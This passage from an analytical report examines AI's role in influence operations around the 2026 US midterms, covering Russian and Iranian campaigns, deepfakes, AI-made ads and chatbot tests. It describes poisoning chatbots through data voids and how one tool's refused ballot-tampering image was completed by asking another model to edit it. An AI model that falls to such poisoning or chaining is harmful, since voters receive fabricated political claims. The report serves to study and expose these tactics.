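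Most of the effect disappeared within a week or two. The researchers compare the campaign to a drug that works only if the patient keeps taking it. They estimate that over the 78 weeks, the 11 stories raised corruption's share of the conversation about Zelensky by about 10 percent. That share was itself about 10 percent, so the increase was roughly one extra post about corruption in every hundred posts about him.

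The campaign released about one story a week across all its subjects. If every story had worked as well as these 11, the campaign would have influenced 7 to 10 percent of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period. But the 11 make up only 17 percent of its known stories, and stories about yachts and jewels may spread unusually easily.

### Whether talk without belief does harm

Warren and colleagues think that studies like Eady and colleagues' study of Twitter in 2016 may miss much of an operation's effect. If a woman retells the yacht story in her own words, researchers who track only the original posts will count her friends as people the story never reached. When they compare those friends with people who saw the posts, they will underestimate the effect. Eady and colleagues counted retweets, which made up most of the exposure by election day, but they couldn't count retellings.

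The Clemson researchers also argue that propaganda can change policy without changing what voters believe. Politicians judge their supporters' views partly by what those supporters discuss, and earlier research on Twitter found that legislators more often follow the public in choosing subjects to discuss than lead it. A member of Congress who keeps seeing posts about Zelensky's yachts may conclude that his voters want to stop paying for Ukraine's defence, even if half of the people posting are joking.

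The stories seem to reach politicians. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the yacht story soon after it appeared and used it to argue against funding Ukraine. Vice President JD Vance also repeated one of the campaign's stories, according to Meduza. Support for Ukraine fell over two years among Americans who lean Republican, but not among Democrats.

The argument that the stories changed a policy is plausible but unproven. Greene opposed the aid before she heard the claims about yachts, and Republican voters heard plenty of criticism of Ukraine from their own leaders. A direct test would compare how legislators voted with how much their supporters had discussed the stories.

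The rise in searches is harder to interpret, because someone who looks up "Zelensky Bugatti" may believe the story or may be checking it. A person who finds the CBS News article, which links the story to earlier Russian fabrications about yachts and Cartier jewellery, benefits from searching. Fact-checkers examined nearly all of the 11 stories, often quickly, but few people on X shared their work, and posts supporting the idea that Zelensky is corrupt outnumbered posts debunking it by more than 27 to 1. People were probably more likely to find a correction by searching than by staying on X.

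Searching can do harm when reliable outlets haven't covered a subject. Researchers put questions on contested subjects to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from GDI, a group that tracks disinformation. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. The researchers were looking for gaps in news coverage, so this is not a general error rate.

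Some Russian operators are planning for such searches. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The documents outline a network of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would capture search traffic and influence chatbots. A story that sends people searching would be much more dangerous if the operators also owned the pages those people found. The search data for the 11 Zelensky stories show that people were curious, but not what they read or whether they believed it.

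### What the results imply about volume

Both Russian campaigns depended more on distribution than on the volume Haugen warns about. In 2016, 1 percent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 percent of the Russian posts in people's feeds. Storm-1516 got its results with about one new story a week, which it paid influencers to spread. These payments can be small. One American influencer told CNN in 2024 that a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud.

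Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, came closest to testing many versions of one message. They had ChatGPT paraphrase false posts from two real campaigns, one about a stolen 2020 election and one about the Covid pandemic. They then showed posts to 1,200 Americans. Seven out of ten posts were identical copies for one group and differently worded versions for another. A control group saw unrelated posts.

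The varied versions did not significantly increase belief in the claims compared with either the copies or the control posts. On a six-point scale, belief in the exact claim was 0.13 points higher than in the control group, with a 95 percent interval from −0.02 to 0.29. Republicans showed a larger increase than Democrats, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

People who saw the varied versions did think more of the public agreed with the broader false story, which lends a little support to Schroeder and colleagues' worry about synthetic consensus. The copies produced no statistically significant increase over the control group, but the difference between copies and varied versions wasn't significant either. Only the copies made people less willing to share the posts. Rewording didn't disguise the campaign, since people who saw copies and people who saw varied versions both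 rated the posts' intent to persuade above 5 out of 6.

Because the control group saw no version of the claim, this experiment cannot show whether seven versions persuade more than one. No study appears to have measured that, in an experiment or on a real platform. There is some reason to expect an effect, because psychologists have found that repeating a claim makes it seem truer, at least until people feel that someone is trying to persuade them and start to resist. Dash and colleagues add that repetition works better when spread over time, so their single session may understate the effect.

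Repetition works only if several versions reach the same person. If exposure is as concentrated as it was in 2016, most of the extra versions will reach a small group of people who already agree. To find out whether the extra versions have any effect, researchers would have to place one, three or ten versions in randomly chosen users' feeds and ask those users about the claim weeks later. This would be very difficult without the platforms' help.

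## What was seen in the 2026 midterms

If influence operations have become as cheap and good as Haugen believes, there should have been many of them in the months before 3 November 2026. If the technique she describes works, the operations that were exposed should have used many versions of the same message. Researchers, reporters and AI companies exposed several operations. They learned a good deal about who ran them and how, but less about how many people the operations reached. They learned almost nothing about cost, because nobody has obtained an operator's accounts the way US prosecutors obtained the Internet Research Agency's.

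### What officials knew in October

Two people familiar with US intelligence told Bloomberg that Russia had been the most aggressive foreign government online around the midterms, and that China and Iran were also active (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). One of them said that Russian operators were trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine. Chinese operators were concentrating on races that mattered for US policy towards China, while Iranian operators were attacking trust in the electoral system as a whole. The sources knew of no attempt to interfere with voting equipment or vote counts.

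Drozdiak's article is more cautious than its headline. She writes that foreign operators had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, and that officials and researchers feared the same tactics in the midterms, "although it wasn't clear they were currently doing so". Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told her that Russia had done this in Europe. Anthropic, for instance, had closed accounts that used Claude to spread invented claims about Moldova's president before that country's 2025 election. Siskind also asked why Russia wouldn't do the same in the United States, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

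Officials were less uncertain about AI-made content. On 18 September The New York Times reported that Russia had begun new online operations around the midterms, some using AI-generated disinformation. It cited US intelligence assessments, officials and researchers, according to the Ukrainian news site NV's summary, *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms*. A month later, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes told Politico that Russia was trying to discredit candidates for Congress, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Both men sit on intelligence committees and see classified material. They are also Democrats, and the videos in Meduza's headline attacked their party, but independent researchers had already found those videos.

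### Celebrity videos and false view counts

In September, researchers at Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, found 16 videos with the CNN logo that impersonated celebrities. The videos called Democrats criminals and paedophiles and urged people not to vote for them. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) attributes the videos to Matryoshka, a bot network linked to Russia, and counts at least eight posts on X on 11 and 12 September alone. Bloomberg later named Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher among the people impersonated. It also described scores of other clips that falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

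These videos fit Haugen's description better than anything else from the campaign. In 2016, a believable fake of one film star would have required a skilled effects team, and most propagandists could not have made a series of them. The videos also used different speakers to deliver the same message, which makes them variants in her sense.

The 16 videos shared a logo and a message, and some of the clips Bloomberg described also promoted the same hashtag, #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. Outsiders could easily tell that the videos belonged together, and X could have too, so the changes from one video to the next did not necessarily get them past its moderation. The operators may have varied the celebrities for another reason, such as attracting each one's fans.

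Bots also inflated the view counts. Antibot4Navalny said some of the network's posts jumped to 200,000 views within an hour and then stopped gaining views. Mother Jones reported that one post had probably reached only a few thousand X users. Both figures appear in The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage, so they are less certain than the rest of the story.

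Suppose that each of the 16 videos showed 200,000 views but had 3,000 real viewers. The apparent audience would be 3.2 million, and the real one would be at most 48,000, since some people may have seen several videos. In that case, 98.5 percent of the views would be fake.

Fake views may lead X's ranking software to promote a video or make real viewers think it is popular. They may also impress whoever pays for the operation. OpenAI found that the operators of two other campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, had used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to exaggerate their effectiveness. An operator with a real audience has much less need to buy a fake one, so the Matryoshka videos support Simon and Altay's argument that attention is harder to get than content.

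### The Talarico video

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably made with AI. Jessica Brandt wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that more than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the stories about President Zelensky's yachts.

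The 850,000 figure presumably comes from X's public counter, so it may include repeat views, and it doesn't show how many viewers could vote in Texas. French investigators had found that Storm-1516 made little use of bots in its earlier campaigns, so bots may have inflated this count less than Matryoshka's. Even if only a tenth of the views came from different real people, the video reached more people than the calculation above gives for all 16 celebrity videos combined.

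The operators didn't need the technique Haugen describes to reach that audience. X removed the account, but only after a day, and when a platform takes that long, a single version of a video is enough. Removing the video within ten minutes would have prevented most of the damage.

Storm-1516 had spread a very similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Brandt writes that the group had been remarkably quiet before the Talarico video. If the cost of making videos had been holding it back, it should have released them steadily once AI made them cheaper. It seems more likely that the operators were waiting for a moment when the accusation would hurt Talarico most and he would have little time to answer it.

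AI tools then spread the video's claim, which they couldn't have done in 2016. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of such conduct. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI summary above Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. Reliable outlets had published little about it by then, so the tools had few corrections to draw on.

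Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident, but other Russian operators have targeted them deliberately. A July report by CASM Technology for the British think tank Demos found that chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, according to Drozdiak. Nobody has reported how many voters asked a chatbot about Talarico, but those who did got the story from a source they had chosen to consult, at no extra cost to the operators. Chatbots are therefore an exception to the rule that AI makes content cheap to produce but not to distribute, and Haugen's remarks about tweaking posts don't cover them.

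### Seven invented reporters

On 8 October, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, its report on the Iranian operatives who had placed almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines. Ahmed described these as fabricated news stories that ChatGPT had written. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), a longer account, gives AI a smaller role. The operators gave ChatGPT English drafts, asked it to compare them with an outlet's submission guidelines, approved its revisions and had it write a covering email to the editor. Many of the articles were political commentary whose arguments weren't necessarily false, and the operators deceived readers mainly about who was making those arguments.

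One column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. It was credited to Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly an American freelance writer, who had accounts on four social networks. The publisher didn't check who Hoskins was because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. PeaceVoice hadn't known who he was either, and later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Two readers with editorial experience had accepted the piece on its merits, which is some evidence of its quality.

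Work of this quality was possible in 2016, though. Brandt notes that Russia used a false persona that year to place articles in real alternative news sites. OpenAI compared the seven reporters to "Alice Donovan", an invented journalist from a Russian campaign that came to light in 2017. One fluent freelancer could also have matched the output, which averaged six or seven articles a month between July 2025 and October 2026. AI mostly meant that the operators didn't have to find such a person and trust them with the secret.

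Haugen's reasoning does apply to the pitches. When an editor rejects an article, the operator loses almost nothing, because ChatGPT can adapt it to the next outlet's guidelines in a minute. If one pitch in ten succeeds, publishing 100 articles takes 1,000 pitches, which would be tedious for a person but easy for software. OpenAI counted the published articles, but the number of rejections would better measure how much persistence the operation needed.

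OpenAI rated this operation four on its six-point scale for the impact of influence operations because it had got into established media, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists*. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, though far fewer people would have read an opinion piece about Iran. The articles were mainly about the war between the United States and Iran that broke out in 2026. The operators also generated social media comments, a minority of which were about American domestic politics. The operation took place during the midterm campaign but was only partly about the midterms.

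The personas were easier to identify from their account data than from their prose, and using ChatGPT to improve their English did not hide that data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's public information about Hoskins placed his account in Iran, and that X's showed he had connected through a "West Asia" version of its app. Meta had removed his Instagram account in August, two months before OpenAI's report.

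The other operation in OpenAI's report relied more on people. Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and they seem to have produced most of its original content. OpenAI called the center the most complex front of its kind that it had disrupted in two and a half years. The operators had access to cheap AI text but still hired staff, presumably because local people have contacts and credibility that a chatbot can't supply.

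The table compares the three operations that reached Americans. No cost is known for any of them.

| Operation | Operator | What AI did | Reported audience | Many versions of one message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity videos | Matryoshka, linked to Russia | Impersonated famous people | Up to 200,000 views a post, mostly fake | Yes, at least 16 |
| Talarico video | Storm-1516, linked to Russia | Probably made the video | Over 850,000 in a day | No evidence of it |
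| Invented reporters | Operators in Iran | Revised articles, wrote pitches and comments | Unknown | Articles fitted to each outlet |

The operation that used the most variants probably had the smallest real audience for each item. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the sample is biased because researchers tend to find operations that repeat themselves or attract attention. An operation with thousands of well-disguised variants, each seen by a few hundred people, could have run throughout the autumn without appearing in this table. The network of 200,000 accounts that X reported in August had almost no audience, but it does show that operators can assemble accounts in large numbers.

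### AI in campaign advertising

The largest AI figures from the 2026 campaign are for political advertisements, not covert operations. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, listed at least 164 advertisements that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), published on 4 September. By mid-October it had found 220, on which advertisers had spent at least $137 million, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. After the vote, the news organisation Poynter put the total at $187 million. Deck (2026) cites that figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and adds that it is more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle, which implies that the 2024 amount was less than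 about $62,000.

The $187 million doesn't prove Haugen right about an explosion of AI propaganda, because it is what advertisers paid, mostly to television stations and online platforms, to show the advertisements, not to make them. In mid-October the average was about $620,000 per advertisement. Even if AI had made every advertisement for free, the campaigns would still have had to pay that money to show them. The total was about 15 times the Internet Research Agency's whole 2016 budget.

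Campaigns also did the opposite of what Haugen describes, making a few hundred advertisements and paying to show them repeatedly. The operator she describes makes endless versions and pays nobody to show them. Campaigns don't need to hide their role either. US law requires them to state who paid for a television advertisement, and candidates want credit for the advertisements that work.

The growth since 2024 shows that AI video has become good enough for professional campaigns to use under their own names. The New York Times reported, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), that Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80 percent of the advertisements on the October list, many showing opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Deck gives their share after the vote as 90 percent.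 Still, $187 million is about 1 percent of the more than $15 billion that Simon and Altay cite for political advertising in the 2024 cycle.

Some of these advertisements could mislead voters as badly as a foreign fake. A viewer may know that a candidate's opponent paid for a video and still not realise that the embrace it shows never took place. More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they used AI, according to a report described in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). No federal law regulates AI in political advertising, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). State laws differ, so many advertisers could leave the notice out, according to *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026).

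### What chatbots agreed to make

Between February and August 2026, and again in October, the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, ran the tests of popular chatbots that Norden and Harris described. Ahmed, who worked on the tests, reports that the chatbots did well with text. The researchers used the profiles and feeds of real election deniers to present false claims to six chatbots, and all six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure. The chatbots did make small mistakes. Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

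The results for images, audio and video were much worse. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including fakes of a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters and of a raid on a voter registration drive. When the researchers asked the chatbots whether the fakes were real, most answered wrongly, sometimes about images they had made. The chatbots still failed after a California law began requiring companies to offer free detection tools. A voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious picture may therefore become more convinced that it is genuine.

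Refusals were also easy to undo. When asked for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway, a video and image generator, made the scene with ordinary letters instead of ballots. The researchers uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, and it did. As with a platform's filter, an operator can keep trying, moving from one tool to the next until the picture is finished, and no single company sees the whole attempt.

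By October some of the tools had become more permissive. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. OpenAI's ChatGPT had become stricter. Earlier in the year, its fast version had removed a "fictional" label from a fake government memo when asked, while a slower version had refused. In October the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo instead, and the slower one still refused. Companies can evidently fix such problems within months if they want to.

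Refusals would have done little to stop the Iranian operators. Many honest writers also ask chatbots to make an opinion column fit a newspaper's guidelines, and the wording of the request doesn't show whether the column is propaganda, just as a single post often doesn't show that a persona is fake. OpenAI caught the group by investigating a cluster of accounts. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company has uncovered 30 covert operations in two and a half years.

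AI companies also borrowed a practice from social media firms. On election day, Newton (2026) reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that the leading AI laboratories had set up teams to watch for trouble as people voted. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September, but their tools repeated the accusation against Talarico the following month. Microsoft had warned in its announcement that election information "changes quickly", and its chatbot then ran into that problem.

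### Fewer people looking

The federal government did much less to detect influence operations in 2026 than in 2024. The Trump administration has dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, an intelligence office that Brandt used to direct, saying they curtailed free speech. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, told Drozdiak. A White House spokeswoman replied that the administration was protecting elections by prosecuting election crimes and making voting systems more secure.

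Local election officials lost help as well. After 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave them training and free services, and supported a centre where they exchanged warnings with companies and national security officials. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that much of this has gone since early 2025. He added that many officials wouldn't take the help if it came back, because they no longer trust the federal government. Hendrix had heard state administrators say they had filled the gaps themselves and were ready for the midterms.

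These cuts make the record of 2026 harder to interpret. A short list of known operations could mean that few took place, or that fewer people were looking for them. Most of the public evidence came from AI companies, a network-analysis firm, NewsGuard and small groups such as Antibot4Navalny. OpenAI and Anthropic can see only activity on their own models, so they miss operators who run open models on their own computers. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent users of ChatGPT and Claude and underrepresent more careful operators.

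### After the vote

In the first month after the election, much more information appeared about advertising than about covert operations. Analysts can total ad spending from public records and advertising databases, but finding out whether a covert operation changed anything takes much longer. No study published by early December appears to have measured an effect of AI-made propaganda on the midterm vote.

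Linvill and Warren, the Clemson researchers who measured the spread of the Zelensky stories, discussed the midterms with Jackson and Hendrix in an interview published on 6 December. Linvill said that Storm-1516 had put out new stories as recently as the week before. The campaign therefore continued after the election, which fits his view that it aims to influence what people talk about over a long period. Drozdiak had made the related point in October that an operation may try to change opinion on support for Ukraine rather than on any one candidate, so its effect can't be judged from the result of a single race.

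Researchers could still use the Clemson method on posts about Talarico to measure how much of the conversation turned to the video and how quickly people stopped discussing it. They could tell whether the video lost him votes only if they had surveyed the same Texans before and after it appeared.
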